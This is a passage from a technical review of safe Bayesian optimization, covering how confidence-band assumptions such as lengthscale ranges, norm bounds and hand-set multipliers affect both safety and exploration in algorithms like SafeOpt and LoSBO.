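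$$M^{1/(2k+1)}\, n^{-k/(2k+1)}.$$

This holds even when the true density is much smoother than the class requires. If the user fixes the interval's length before seeing the data, the interval does equally well, up to a constant factor.

The proof compares two densities, one rougher than the other, that have different values at the point but produce almost indistinguishable data. An honest interval must usually contain the rougher density's value when that density is true. Because the data look almost the same either way, the interval must also often contain that value when the smoother density is true. The same argument applies to every mixture of the two, so the interval has to be long enough to cover much of the distance between their values.

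$M$ plays a similar role to the shortest lengthscale in a stated range. Halving a bump's width while keeping its height quadruples its second derivative. With $k = 2$, allowing for these narrower bumps makes the shortest honest interval about a third longer, even if the true function has none.

Low noted that the same analysis works for regression, and Genovese and Wasserman (2006), in *Adaptive Confidence Bands*, carried it out for whole bands. They conclude that the width depends on "the greatest roughness we are willing to assume", and they find this unsatisfactory because people hold such assumptions loosely and can hardly check them. The difficulty comes from functions that are close to a smooth function on average but have isolated spikes. Genovese and Wasserman therefore let the band cover a simplified function without the spikes instead of the true one. This is reasonable for describing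 the main features of a curve, but in a safety constraint, a spike that the band leaves out may be where the system crashes.

*On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (Hoffmann and Nickl, 2011) shows that, for two levels of smoothness, an honest adaptive band exists only if the class excludes rougher functions that are too close to the smooth ones for a statistical test to separate them. The necessary gap shrinks as $n$ grows. Without this exclusion, there is still a band that eventually reaches the stated coverage for each fixed function, but the sample size it needs depends on the function, so a user would never know whether the sample was large enough.

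They also show that, without further assumptions, the data cannot reliably determine the size limit of the class, which corresponds to the norm bound $B$. Yet a natural prior gives the excluded functions a vanishingly small probability. The two camps disagree partly because a Bayesian can neglect these functions, whereas someone who needs a guarantee for one particular robot must still account for them.

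In *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*, Bull (2011) proves that assuming self-similarity is both necessary and sufficient for adaptive bands. A self-similar function has a similar norm at large and small scales, so its coarse detail indicates how much fine detail to expect. But this assumption doesn't make every band valid. The failure that Hadji and Szábo proved for lengthscales fitted by maximum likelihood occurs for every function that is self-similar in their closely related sense. Widening the bands by a constant restores coverage only for a much smaller class of extremely smooth functions.

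Restricting the function's shape can also help. Low mentions that intervals can adapt to some kinds of unknown smoothness if the function only rises or only falls, and *Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions under shape constraints* (2013) pursues this approach. An engineer may well know that overshoot only increases with a certain gain. Measurements at two gains then bound the overshoot between them, but they don't limit how far the safety margin falls beyond the highest gain measured.

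These theorems allow valid bands, but only ones at least as wide as the roughest admissible function requires. The envelope over a stated range has the same property. The theorems even assume observations throughout the domain, which a safe algorithm doesn't have.

### The milder limit on regret

Liu and Singh (2023), in *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits*, proved a related result for optimization with one input. If an algorithm doesn't know which of two Matérn kernels with different smoothness is right, it can't achieve the best possible growth rate of regret for both. An algorithm that is optimal for the smoother functions explores too little to be optimal for the rougher ones.

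For example, if an algorithm has the best rate for a kernel with $\nu = 5/2$, which is regret of about $T^{0.58}$ after $T$ rounds, it must have regret of at least order $T^{0.81}$ on some function from the space of the rougher kernel with $\nu = 1/2$. An algorithm designed for the rougher kernel could achieve $T^{0.75}$, which is lower by a factor of about 1.7 over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Liu and Singh also show that CORRAL, an existing method that divides the rounds among several candidate algorithms, can match their limit up to logarithmic factors.

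The average regret still tends to zero, as it does for A-GP-UCB, so not knowing the kernel only makes an optimizer learn more slowly.

### What each method takes from outside the data

Since the measurements can't exclude a hidden drop, each method has to exclude it by assumption.

| Assumption | Why it excludes a hidden drop | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| Stated range and norm bound | No feature is steeper or deeper than these allow | Physics, or full measurements of similar systems |
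| Hyperprior | Functions with such a drop are rare | Data from many similar systems |
| Extra smoothness | The trend in the norm on coarse grids continues on finer ones | Exact evaluations that carry no danger |
| Sampling model | The true function is no more unusual than the simulated ones | Data from many similar systems |
| Lipschitz constant | No slope is steeper than $L$ | Physics, or a detailed simulation |

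Measurements alone cannot establish a Lipschitz constant $L$, just as they cannot establish a norm bound. The steepest slope between two exact measurements is only a lower limit on $L$, because the function may be steeper elsewhere. The argument for using $L$ is that engineers can obtain it in other ways. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving it from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulations, and leaves practitioners to judge case by case whether it is reliable.

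Assuming a bound $L$ on the slope has the greatest advantage over assuming a norm bound when a physical law limits the slope directly. The advantage is smaller when $L$ comes from a simulation, because the method of Wenzel and colleagues could estimate a norm from the same simulation.

Wenzel and colleagues also argue that users can easily detect a function outside the kernel's function space, because the norm of the interpolant then grows without limit as the points become denser. The theorem is correct, but any finite set of points gives a finite norm, so a user who sees the norm level off still has to assume that it won't rise again on a finer grid.

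### Learning the prior from past tasks

Data from other systems can support these assumptions in a way that more data from the same safe region cannot. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) use measurements from earlier tasks, such as safe searches on the same robot under different conditions. They assume these tasks are representative of the new one, for instance because the old and new tasks are all independent draws from the same random process.

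Their method first chooses a lengthscale and signal variance.

1. For each past task, fit a GP to the first $t$ measurements and predict the later ones. Repeat this for every $t$.
2. At each of 20 confidence levels between 80% and 100%, check whether the intervals contain at least the required share of the later measurements.
3. Among the hyperparameters that pass every check, choose those with the smallest average standard deviation.

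A larger signal variance or a shorter lengthscale almost always makes the intervals more conservative. Each trial therefore rules out a range of other combinations of the two hyperparameters, and in one example 20 trials were enough to come very close to the best safe choice.

The second stage learns a more detailed prior, with neural networks determining the GP's mean and kernel. It uses F-PACOH, a method from *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space* (Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues, 2021). That paper found that earlier methods of this kind were often grossly overconfident. F-PACOH penalises the learned prior for departing from an ordinary GP, so the prior behaves like that GP where past data are scarce. The first stage supplies the ordinary GP's hyperparameters.

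Rothfuss and colleagues tested this on two families of artificial functions and on a simulated high-precision positioning system for inspecting chip wafers. In the simulation, they tuned three controller gains while limiting vibration. They had 400 measurements from each of 20 past tasks, which differed in how far the machine had to move, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres. Searches with the learned priors found good settings much faster than SafeOpt and a related algorithm, GoOSE, did with only the first-stage hyperparameters. None of the searches violated the safety constraint.

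They also ran GoOSE in a simulation of the positioning system with a grid of hyperparameters. Every combination that passed the checks on past data led to safe searches, which is good evidence that the checks are useful for that system. Some of the other combinations were unsafe, so it was right to run this test in simulation.

The main comparison by Rothfuss and colleagues used as few as four new tasks, with five runs each. If violations occurred on 20% of tasks, there would still be a 41% chance of seeing none in four tasks. Rothfuss and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail to ensure safety if there is too little past data or the new task differs systematically from the old ones.

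To imitate realistic records, Rothfuss and colleagues generated the past data by running SafeOpt with conservative hyperparameters, and kept only safe observations. The checks test some extrapolation, since later measurements in a search can lie outside the region covered by earlier ones, but they never include a setting where the function fell below the safety limit. If every past search stopped before a sharp drop in the function, the records contain little information about how steep the drop was, so records of actual failures would be especially valuable. Someone also had to choose the conservative hyperparameters for the first searches, before there were any past tasks to learn from.

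### Evidence that would settle the question

An engineer could take a sample of systems from one class, such as one model of quadrotor, and measure the constraint function over the whole domain, including the unsafe settings. This is feasible in a simulator or with prototypes that the engineer is willing to damage. Accurate measurements at every point of a finite grid, such as the 10,000 pairs of drone gains, determine the function's norm on that grid under any kernel. For the sampled systems, the engineer then needs no assumptions about the function on the grid.

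Applying the result to a new system requires a statistical assumption. If the new system and $n$ measured ones are independent draws from the same population, the probability that the new one has a larger norm than all the others is at most $1/(n+1)$. This bound is 4.8% for 20 measured systems and 1% for 99.

The engineer could also test the whole procedure by running the safe search on the stored functions with the assumed range and counting the unsafe experiments. If 299 independently chosen systems produced no failure, the engineer could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of systems in the population they were drawn from would fail. A simulator can easily supply that many runs, but the conclusion then also depends on whether the simulator reproduces the real system's abrupt changes near its safety limit.

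There is no such population for a single unusual machine, and its engineer may not have a simulator that is accurate near the limit. The engineer then needs a physical argument for how fast the constraint can change, and more measurements from the safe region can't replace that argument.

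## How wider bounds slow or stop safe exploration

An engineer who has no physical reason to choose a narrow range of lengthscales has to choose a wide one, which widens the band. The search may then need more experiments, or it may never leave its starting point. A calculation with a single measurement shows when to expect each outcome.

### How far one measurement reaches

Suppose the engineer measures a value $f_0 > 0$ without noise at one setting, and the safety threshold is 0. The kernel is squared exponential with unit signal variance, so its value at distance $r$ is $k(r) = \exp(-r^2/2\ell^2)$. The GP mean there is $f_0 k(r)$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-k(r)^2}$. Without noise the multiplier is just $B$, so the algorithm certifies the setting if

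$$f_0\,k(r) \ge B\sqrt{1-k(r)^2}.$$

Squaring both sides gives $k(r)^2 \ge B^2/(B^2+f_0^2)$. Since $k(r)^2 = \exp(-r^2/\ell^2)$, the algorithm certifies everything up to the radius

$$r = \ell\sqrt{\ln\!\left(1+\frac{f_0^2}{B^2}\right)}.$$

With $f_0 = 1$, $B = 2$ and $\ell = 0.5$, this certified radius is 0.236. An engineer who also wants to guard against lengthscales down to 0.2 can use a single GP with $\ell = 0.2$ and raise $B$ to 3.16, as Bull's lemma requires. The radius then falls to 0.062, about a quarter of what it was.

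Most of this loss comes from the lengthscale. With $\ell = 0.2$ and $B$ left at 2, the radius is 0.094. An envelope over every lengthscale in the range would give the same radius. The rest of the loss comes from raising $B$.

When $B$ is much larger than $f_0$, the radius is close to $\ell f_0/B$. Halving the lengthscale or doubling the norm bound therefore halves the distance that one measurement can certify. The extreme bands from earlier sections, with an average width of 95 or a multiplier of 103, certify nothing new.

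The correction to $B$ compounds with the number of inputs, so the loss does too. The table uses the same range, 0.2 to 0.5, for every input. Its last two columns show how many points a regular grid on a domain of width 1 needs for the measured setting's nearest neighbour to lie within the certified radius.

| Inputs | Raised $B$ | Certified radius | Grid points, $\ell = 0.5$ and $B = 2$ | Grid points, $\ell = 0.2$ and raised $B$ |
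|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.062 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 0.040 | 36 | 729 |
| 3 | 7.91 | 0.025 | 216 | 68,921 |
| 5 | 19.8 | 0.010 | 7,776 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 195 | 0.001 | 60 million | about $10^{30}$ |

The envelope's radius stays at 0.094 in any number of dimensions because the envelope doesn't raise $B$. In high dimensions, how the engineer covers the range can matter more than the range itself.

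### Slow expansion and a permanent halt

On a one-dimensional grid with spacing 0.1, a search with a radius of 0.236 can move from the single measured setting to the two nearest settings on each side. A search with a radius of 0.062 can only repeat the experiment it has already run, so it never reaches a new setting. The envelope's radius of 0.094 is also slightly smaller than the grid spacing, so it doesn't reach a new setting either.

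With noisy measurements, repeating the experiment might seem to help. After $N$ readings at the same setting, the variance at distance $r$ is

$$\sigma_N^2(r) = 1 - \frac{k(r)^2}{1+\lambda/N},$$

which never falls below $1-k(r)^2$. Repetition removes the uncertainty about the measured setting, but most of the uncertainty at a distant one comes from what the function might do in between. Meanwhile the multiplier grows. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* gives the nominal multiplier for a full GP, and when all the readings come from one setting it reduces to

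$$\beta_N = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\!\left(1+\frac N\lambda\right) + 2\ln\frac1\delta}.$$

Take $\ell = 0.5$ and $B = 2$ again, with $R = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.01$ and an average reading of 1. One reading certifies settings up to a distance of 0.071. Ten readings extend this to 0.081, but after 10,000 it is back to 0.073. Once noise enters the nominal bound, even the search with the less cautious assumptions is stuck on this grid for good. (The original SafeOpt would keep the 0.081, since it never withdraws a certificate.)

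A finer grid can allow a stalled search to continue. Suppose the cautious search, with $\ell = 0.2$ and $B = 3.16$, can take a noiseless measurement at a distance of 0.06 and again finds the value 1. Together, the two measurements show that the function is nearly level there. The certified region now extends to 0.163, so the second step is longer than the first. A continuous domain always has some setting inside the certified radius, and measuring new points near the edge of the safe set can keep the set growing.

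The steps shrink as the function approaches the threshold. Under the same assumptions, a single measurement of 0.1 has a certified radius of only 0.006. If the route to better settings passes through a barely safe region, the cautious search may need a great many experiments to cross it.

SafeOpt needs a finite grid of settings to identify expanders, so the user can refine the grid but not remove it. LoS-GP-UCB, a variant of LoSBO that Fiedler and colleagues designed for problems with more inputs, doesn't use expanders and searches the continuous safe set directly. However, it uses a slope limit to certify that settings are safe, so it doesn't help when the user has only a kernel and a norm bound.

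### What the exploration guarantee promises

SafeOpt's theorem measures success against what the search could reach. Sui and colleagues start from a set $S$ of safe settings and suppose that the algorithm has learned $f$ on it to within an accuracy $\varepsilon$. One step of expansion then gives

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \{x : f(x') - \varepsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \text{ for some } x' \in S\}.$$

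Repeating this step until nothing changes gives the reachable set. The theorem guarantees that, after enough rounds, the algorithm recommends a setting within $\varepsilon$ of the best one in that set. If nothing outside the seed set qualifies, the reachable set is just the seed set, and an algorithm can meet the guarantee without ever leaving the seed set.

In this original version, the reachable set depends on the slope limit $L$ and not on $B$. A wide GP band delays the search without stopping it, because repeated readings still narrow the band at the measured setting, and $L$ then lets the algorithm certify neighbouring settings. With $L = 5$ and the noise settings above, the algorithm can certify the neighbour at a distance of 0.1 after two readings if $B = 2$, and after 24 if $B = 20$. In the theorem, the number of rounds grows at least as fast as the square of the multiplier.

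When the slope limit is also derived from the norm bound $B$, however, the reachable set shrinks as $B$ grows. Tokmak and colleagues derive it this way in their method for different noise models, replacing $L\,d(x,x')$ with $B\sqrt{2(1-k(x,x'))}$. In the one-measurement example, a single step then reaches 0.258 with $\ell = 0.5$ and $B = 2$, but only 0.064 with $\ell = 0.2$ and $B = 3.16$. On the grid with spacing 0.1, the cautious user's reachable set is therefore just the starting point, and the optimality theorem applies only to that point. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also defines the largest reachable safe set through the GP, as all the points that can be certified safe when the uncertainty over the safe set keeps falling.

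Tokmak and colleagues' theorem also gives no bound on how long the search takes. Their multiplier adds up limits on the individual noise values as if the noise never averaged out, so at a setting the algorithm measures repeatedly, the band's half-width never falls below the limit on a single noise value. They require the multiplier to grow no faster than $\sqrt t$. They don't prove that it meets this requirement, but they report that it did in one simulated robot experiment. Even if the multiplier grows only at that rate, the search can't meet its stopping condition when the user wants accuracy finer than the noise limit.

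The version that Berkenkamp and colleagues flew, which has no slope limit, gives up the exploration guarantee, as Tokmak and colleagues point out.

Wider bounds don't make the search unsafe. If the quadrotor had never been able to leave its starting gains, it would have kept flying stably but badly. That may be acceptable for a drone that already works, but a patient goes untreated if the physician can't move beyond a stimulation setting that has no effect.

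Staying put isn't always possible, because a controller has to apply some input at every moment. If the band is too wide to certify any input as safe, the controller needs a fallback. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* assumes a backup controller and a region in which that controller keeps the system safe indefinitely.

### Measured effects of the band's width

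The clearest measurements come from Fiedler and colleagues, who tested SafeOpt with three norm bounds on 100 functions whose true norm was 10. They ran it 10,000 times per function with each bound, and each run had 20 experiments. Final performance is the function's value at the recommended setting, on a scale from the safety threshold (0%) to the function's maximum (100%).

| Algorithm | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Final performance |
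|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $B = 2.5$ | 3.16% | 0.859% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 10$ (true norm) | 30.40% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 20$ | 68.34% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 90.90% |

Nearly a third of the searches never started, even though the algorithm had the right kernel and the exact norm. Overestimating the norm by a factor of two, which would be a very good guess in practice, raised that share to two thirds.

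Average performance fell much less, from 82% to 77%, but the set-up makes a search that stays near its starting point look better. Fiedler and colleagues drew each starting point from the safe region around the function's maximum, so many searches began at points that already had high values. LoSBO's result also depends on a slope limit only 10% above the true one.

Fiedler and colleagues also tested wrong lengthscales with Matérn kernels. For both algorithms, a lengthscale five times too short hurt the search more than one four times too long. The long lengthscale caused safety violations in SafeOpt. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but only 943 failures in 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. The overall rate can't be higher than the rate for the worst function, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

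Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, varied the lengthscale in a more realistic problem. They tuned the tilt and beamwidth of mobile network antennas in simulation while maintaining coverage. They used 15 networks, with 10 starting points for each and up to 60 iterations, and ran the tests with their standard lengthscale of 1 and again with 4. At a fixed multiplier, the longer lengthscale should quadruple the distance that one measurement certifies, according to the radius formula.

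The longer lengthscale suited the tilt problem, whose functions are smooth, and slightly worsened the results for beamwidth, whose functions vary a lot. A larger safe set therefore doesn't guarantee a better search, since the same kernel also affects which settings are tried next. Castell Blasco and Bouton note that the longer lengthscale raises the risk of choosing unsafe settings, but they report only performance curves, not violation counts, so we can't tell whether the extra exploration led to more violations.

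In control, a band that is too wide can stop the system from operating at all. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* measured how often, across 1,000 test states, a controller could find an input that the band certified as safe. With skewed, chi-squared noise and up to 1,000 data points, that frequency differed greatly among four valid treatments of the noise.

| How the bound treats the noise | States with a certified input |
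|---|---|
| Uses how fast the noise distribution's tail decays | 71.6% at the end |
| Cuts off extreme measurements (new version) | 0% after 50 points |
| Cuts off extreme measurements (2019 version) | none at any stage |
| Uses only the noise variance | none at any stage |

In the second row, the controller lost its ability to act as data accumulated. The level at which that bound cuts off measurements and its allowance for noise both rise with the number of points.

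These success rates are probably too high, because the experiment assumes a norm bound of $B = 1$, which is too small for the unknown function $e^{-x^2}\sin(10x)$. The kernel is squared exponential, with a lengthscale of 0.05 in the notation used here. The function reaches about 0.98 at one state and −0.98 at another 0.31 away. At that lengthscale the two values are practically uncorrelated, so they alone require a norm of at least 1.38, and the function's full norm is about 2.4. A valid bound would widen all four bands. Their ranking would probably stay the same, but the 71.6% success rate might be lower.

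### Tighter bounds when the kernel is known

Some of the width comes from the proof rather than from the user's uncertainty, and recent work has removed much of it. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) finds the largest and smallest values that any function consistent with the data, the norm bound and the noise limits could take, so no valid band that uses the same information can be narrower. The paper extends the same group's 2025 result for noise with limited total energy.

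The improvement comes from letting the measured values reduce the multiplier. Without noise, if $s$ is the function of smallest norm through the data, the multiplier is

$$\sqrt{B^2 - \|s\|_k^2}$$

instead of $B$. The data have already used up part of the complexity budget, and only the rest is available for surprises elsewhere. In the one-measurement example this changes the certified radius to

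$$r = \ell\sqrt{-\ln\!\left(1-\frac{f_0^2}{B^2}\right)}.$$

With $\ell = 0.5$ and $B = 2$, the radius rises from 0.236 to 0.268. In the cautious case, with $\ell = 0.2$ and $B = 3.16$, it rises only from 0.062 to 0.065, because one measurement uses up very little of the larger budget. Since the bound is optimal, a radius above 0.065 would require a stronger assumption or more data.

The engineer can combine the two improvements by keeping $B = 2$ for every lengthscale between 0.2 and 0.5, the same range that stopped the search with a single GP, and taking the envelope of the optimal bands. The radius is then 0.107, so the search can move on the grid with spacing 0.1. Eight kernels are enough to do this rigorously, including the small increase in $B$ that covers the lengthscales between them.

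*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* tightens a different part of the band. The nominal bound multiplies its noise allowance by the standard deviation, which is large far from the data. But noise affects the prediction only through the weights that the GP mean gives to the measurements, and those weights are small far from the data. The new bound therefore scales the noise allowance by the size of the weights and multiplies only $B$ by a slightly reduced standard deviation.

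This makes repeated readings worthwhile again. In the noisy example with $\ell = 0.5$ and $B = 2$, where the nominal bound never certified beyond 0.081, the new bound reaches about 0.19 after ten readings and 0.22 after 100 on a domain of width 1. It approaches the noise-free 0.236 as readings accumulate, so exploration on the grid is briefly delayed instead of permanently halted. For the cautious engineer, the limit is still 0.062.

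The theorem treats the tested settings as fixed in advance, whereas SafeOpt chooses each one from earlier measurements. A user could apply the theorem to a planned series of repeats at the starting point, but using it throughout a search would need a further proof. Lahr and colleagues' bound requires noise with a known limit, but it holds for every noise sequence within that limit, however the settings were chosen.

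Both bounds take the kernel and the norm bound $B$ as given, as does *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*. In 50 simulated pendulum runs for each amount of initial data, its controller gathered about as much information as one using a full GP, even though its band was slightly wider. A separate procedure set $B$ using noise-free samples of the function the controller was supposed to learn.

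### Buying exploration back

More safe data at the start can help a lot. The earlier cautious search, with $\ell = 0.2$, $B = 3.16$ and a grid spacing of 0.1, can move if the engineer already knows three neighbouring settings to be safe and measures 1 at each without noise. The certified region then extends 0.12 beyond the last of them, far enough to include the next grid point, but with only two such settings it doesn't reach that point.

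*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) uses this idea in its algorithm, which spends a preset number of rounds sampling at random inside a known safe region before it starts to optimize. The user has to know this region beforehand, and it has to be large enough for samples from it to identify a safe set that contains the best setting.

Castell Blasco and Bouton instead use an algorithm that finds the antenna whose past behaviour correlates best with the new one's and transfers ten of its data points. With this data, the search reached the best tilt about seven iterations earlier, which would save about a week in a live network with one evaluation a day. Data from poorly matched antennas, with average correlations of 0.15 for tilt and 0.39 for beamwidth, neither helped nor hurt performance.

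In one example, the points borrowed from the old antenna created three separate safe regions, which ordinary SafeOpt could not have done from a single starting point. Nobody had tested those regions on the new antenna, so exploring them safely depended on an additional assumption that the old antenna's data applied closely enough to the new one.

Narrowing the lengthscale range also increases the cautious radius, and the lower end matters more. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the radius from 0.062 to 0.112, while reducing the upper end from 0.5 to 0.3 instead gives only 0.079. A limited budget for prototypes or detailed simulations is therefore better spent on ruling out the shortest lengthscales, even though these are the hardest to exclude with data from the safe region.

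Accepting a higher failure probability $\delta$ increases the certified radius very little, because $\delta$ hardly changes the multiplier. In the cautious case with a single noisy reading, raising $\delta$ tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, lowers the multiplier from 6.9 to 6.2 and increases the certified radius from 0.021 to 0.025.

If failures are tolerable, changing the algorithm makes more sense than adjusting $\delta$. Fiedler and colleagues note that a robot crash sometimes does no damage and only wastes an experiment. They recommend a crash-aware method in that case, because tolerating a few crashes allows bolder exploration and can lead to a better final controller.

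## Whether the bounds used in practice are the bounds that were proved

SafeOpt's safety theorem rarely applies to the algorithm as people run it. The theorem holds only if the confidence bounds use the multiplier from the proof, but most users set the multiplier by hand, usually to 2. They also fix the kernel's hyperparameters in advance, although the right values are often unclear. Searches run this way have tuned many machines without damage, so researchers disagree about how much the missing guarantee matters.

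### Setting the multiplier by hand

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers that used Bayesian optimization to tune controllers and robots on real hardware, 16 of which used safe exploration. They found that most practical applications of safe exploration use a constant multiplier, such as 2 for quadrotors, a rotational drive and an autonomous race car, and 3 for a Furuta pendulum. Fiedler and colleagues also found a case where it was 4, and in 2024 they knew of no SafeOpt implementation that computed the proved value. They inferred that even the original SafeOpt experiments used some rule of thumb. In late 2025, Tokmak and colleagues found that most algorithms of this kind still fix the multiplier.

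Practitioners began replacing the proved multiplier because the one in the original theorem was far too large to use. The computable formula from 2021 gives values between 4 and 5 for functions of norm 2, so the size of the constants is no longer the main obstacle. But the formula requires a bound $B$ on the function's norm, which users rarely know.

At the usual confidence levels, no choice of the norm bound $B$ would give a multiplier of 2. If the noise variance in the GP matches the real noise, the noise term alone is at least $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$, which is 3.0 for $\delta = 0.01$. Even with $B = 0$, which means the function is zero everywhere, the formula gives 2 or less only if the accepted failure probability is at least 13.5%. Two standard deviations give a 95% interval for a normal variable, but only at one input and for one data set. Fiedler and colleagues objected in 2021 that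 nobody can derive such a multiplier from real properties of the system, whereas the norm bound, the noise limit and $\delta$ each have a clear meaning.

Fixing the hyperparameters is closer to what the theorem requires, because its proof assumes a kernel chosen before the data arrive. The most common choice in safe exploration is a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 3/2$ and short lengthscales. The violations that Stenger and colleagues mention come from a 2019 study of autonomous racing by Wischnewski and colleagues, who attributed them to misspecified hyperparameters. The review lists the same study among those that used short lengthscales, fixed hyperparameters and a multiplier of 2. It is unclear from the review whether the violations happened with those settings or led the team to adopt them.

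Stenger and colleagues note that favouring longer lengthscales in the estimates has shown great potential in ordinary Bayesian optimization, even with many parameters. In safe exploration, this narrows the confidence band, which can make the problem worse.

### How often SafeOpt broke the constraint

In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues tested a multiplier of 2 under favourable conditions, giving the GP the exact kernel that generated the test functions. They drew 100 functions of norm 10 on the interval from −2 to 2, using a squared exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 0.14. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether the band contained the whole function.

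On average, the band failed to contain the whole function in 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, close to the maximum of 45 possible for that average. This suggests that the band failed almost every time on some functions and almost never on many others.

That result alone does not show that SafeOpt would be unsafe. According to the paper, all the measurements lay between 0 and 1, so the band may have failed mostly in places a safe search would not have reached for a long time. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, in the experiment described earlier with a million searches per algorithm. They set each safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that part of the domain was unsafe.

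"On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization" compares SafeOpt using a hand-set multiplier with Real-β-SafeOpt, which recomputes the proved multiplier after every measurement. The experiments use $\delta = 0.01$ and norm bounds of 10 (the true norm), 20 (looser but still valid) and 2.5 (too small). The paper also tests LoSBO, which certifies settings as safe using only a limit on the function's slope and a limit on the noise.

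| Algorithm | Approximate multiplier | Runs with a violation, all functions | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, set by hand | 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, $B = 2.5$ | 3 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, $B = 10$ (true norm) | 10.5 | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, $B = 20$ | 20.5 | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 2, but not for safety | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

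The multipliers for Real-β-SafeOpt come from the formula, using the uniform noise of ±0.01 that the paper gives for its main experiments. An earlier passage in the paper describes normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which would make the multipliers larger.

The paper's text introduces the 28.62% violation rate as the result for one randomly generated function, but the table shows that this was the worst function of the 100. Across all functions, about 4% of runs broke the constraint. That average is useful to an engineer who expects a typical function from this collection, but it doesn't rule out a 29% rate when the engineer needs a guarantee for one particular machine.

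The frequentist guarantee has to hold for every function separately. With $B = 2.5$, SafeOpt failed on the worst function more than 13 times as often as allowed, even though the average violation rate of 0.859% was below the permitted 1%.

These runs also test the hand-set multiplier of 3 that some practitioners use, because the formula gives about the same value. Compared with a multiplier of 2, it cut violations by more than three quarters, and final performance was practically the same. The share of searches that never started rose only from 1.93% to 3.16%. A user who wants a constant multiplier therefore has little reason to choose 2 over 3 on functions like these.

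With the true norm, none of the million runs broke the constraint, although the guarantee allowed up to 10,000 failures. So the proved multiplier was probably larger than these functions needed. Fiedler and colleagues tested no multipliers between 3 and 10.5, so we don't know whether a multiplier of 5 would have kept even the worst function's failure rate below 1%.

LoSBO had no violations and the best final performance. It also used a multiplier of 2, but only to choose among settings it had already certified. LoSBO had an advantage because Fiedler and colleagues calculated its slope limit from the test function. Real-β-SafeOpt had the same advantage, since it received that slope limit too and, in one version, the exact norm.

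LoSBO still performed best on functions from a Matérn kernel, even when the GP modelled them with a squared exponential kernel of the same lengthscale. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the correct lengthscale mattered more than the correct kernel family.

SafeOpt used a correct slope limit in all these runs. Fiedler and colleagues left out the version without a slope limit, which is popular in robotics, so their figures don't directly measure its failure rate.

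### The case for hand-set multipliers

Practitioners have used safe exploration to tune quadrotors, pendulums, drives and legged robots. Berkenkamp and colleagues' drone improved over 30 experiments without a safety violation, using a multiplier of 2 on the posterior standard deviation. Even Fiedler and colleagues accept that a constant multiplier can be a useful heuristic. They conclude that these algorithms behave cautiously in practice but do not meet a hard safety requirement.

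The usual settings on hardware may also be safer than those in the 2024 test, which used a squared exponential kernel and did not choose the lengthscale conservatively. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues varied the multiplier between 2 and the proved value on functions of norm 2. When the multiplier was close to 2, the band failed far more than 1% of the time with a squared exponential kernel, but it never failed with a Matérn kernel, even at 2.

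A search with a hand-set multiplier can still be cautious if its kernel is, so the multiplier alone isn't enough to judge how cautious a search was. Multiplying the signal's standard deviation by 5 divides every function's norm by 5, so the 2024 test functions would have norm 2 instead of 10. Apart from the noise term, a multiplier of 2 would then be large enough for all of them. Berkenkamp and colleagues' advice to assume a large signal variance and short lengthscales could therefore provide much of the width that a small multiplier leaves out.

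These are good reasons to expect few accidents, but they don't establish a low failure rate. If 16 independent searches all finished without a violation, that would still be compatible with a failure rate of 17% per search at the 95% confidence level. The machines in published studies also differ from one another, and a team whose robot crashed may be less likely to publish.

Some of the successful constants may also have been found partly by trial and error. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a user who adjusts the multiplier until the violations stop is running a different algorithm, one whose tuning phase can cause damage. They conclude that hand-set and proved multipliers cannot be meaningfully compared. This seems too strong, since their own table compares the two on violations and performance, and the result is informative.

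*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a rule that adjusts the multiplier during the search, based on a running total. The total rises after each violation and falls slightly after each safe experiment. With a target violation rate of 5%, one violation offsets 19 safe experiments. If the total stays within limits, the long-run violation rate approaches the target. The rule is sensible when failures do little harm, but it corrects a multiplier that is too small only after violations occur, so it can't protect a machine that one failure would destroy.

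### How test functions can hide failures

Simulations allow far more runs than hardware, but their results depend on how the researcher generates the functions. Fiedler and colleagues raised this problem in 2021 and, as far as they knew, were the first to do so.

The standard method builds a function by adding up copies of the kernel, here between 5 and 200 of them, with random locations and weights, and then rescaling the sum to the desired norm. The alternative used an orthonormal basis of the kernel's function space, meaning a set of functions that each have norm 1 and are orthogonal to one another, and combined between 5 and 50 of them with random weights. Functions from the second method made sharper turns, although they had the same norm under the same kernel.

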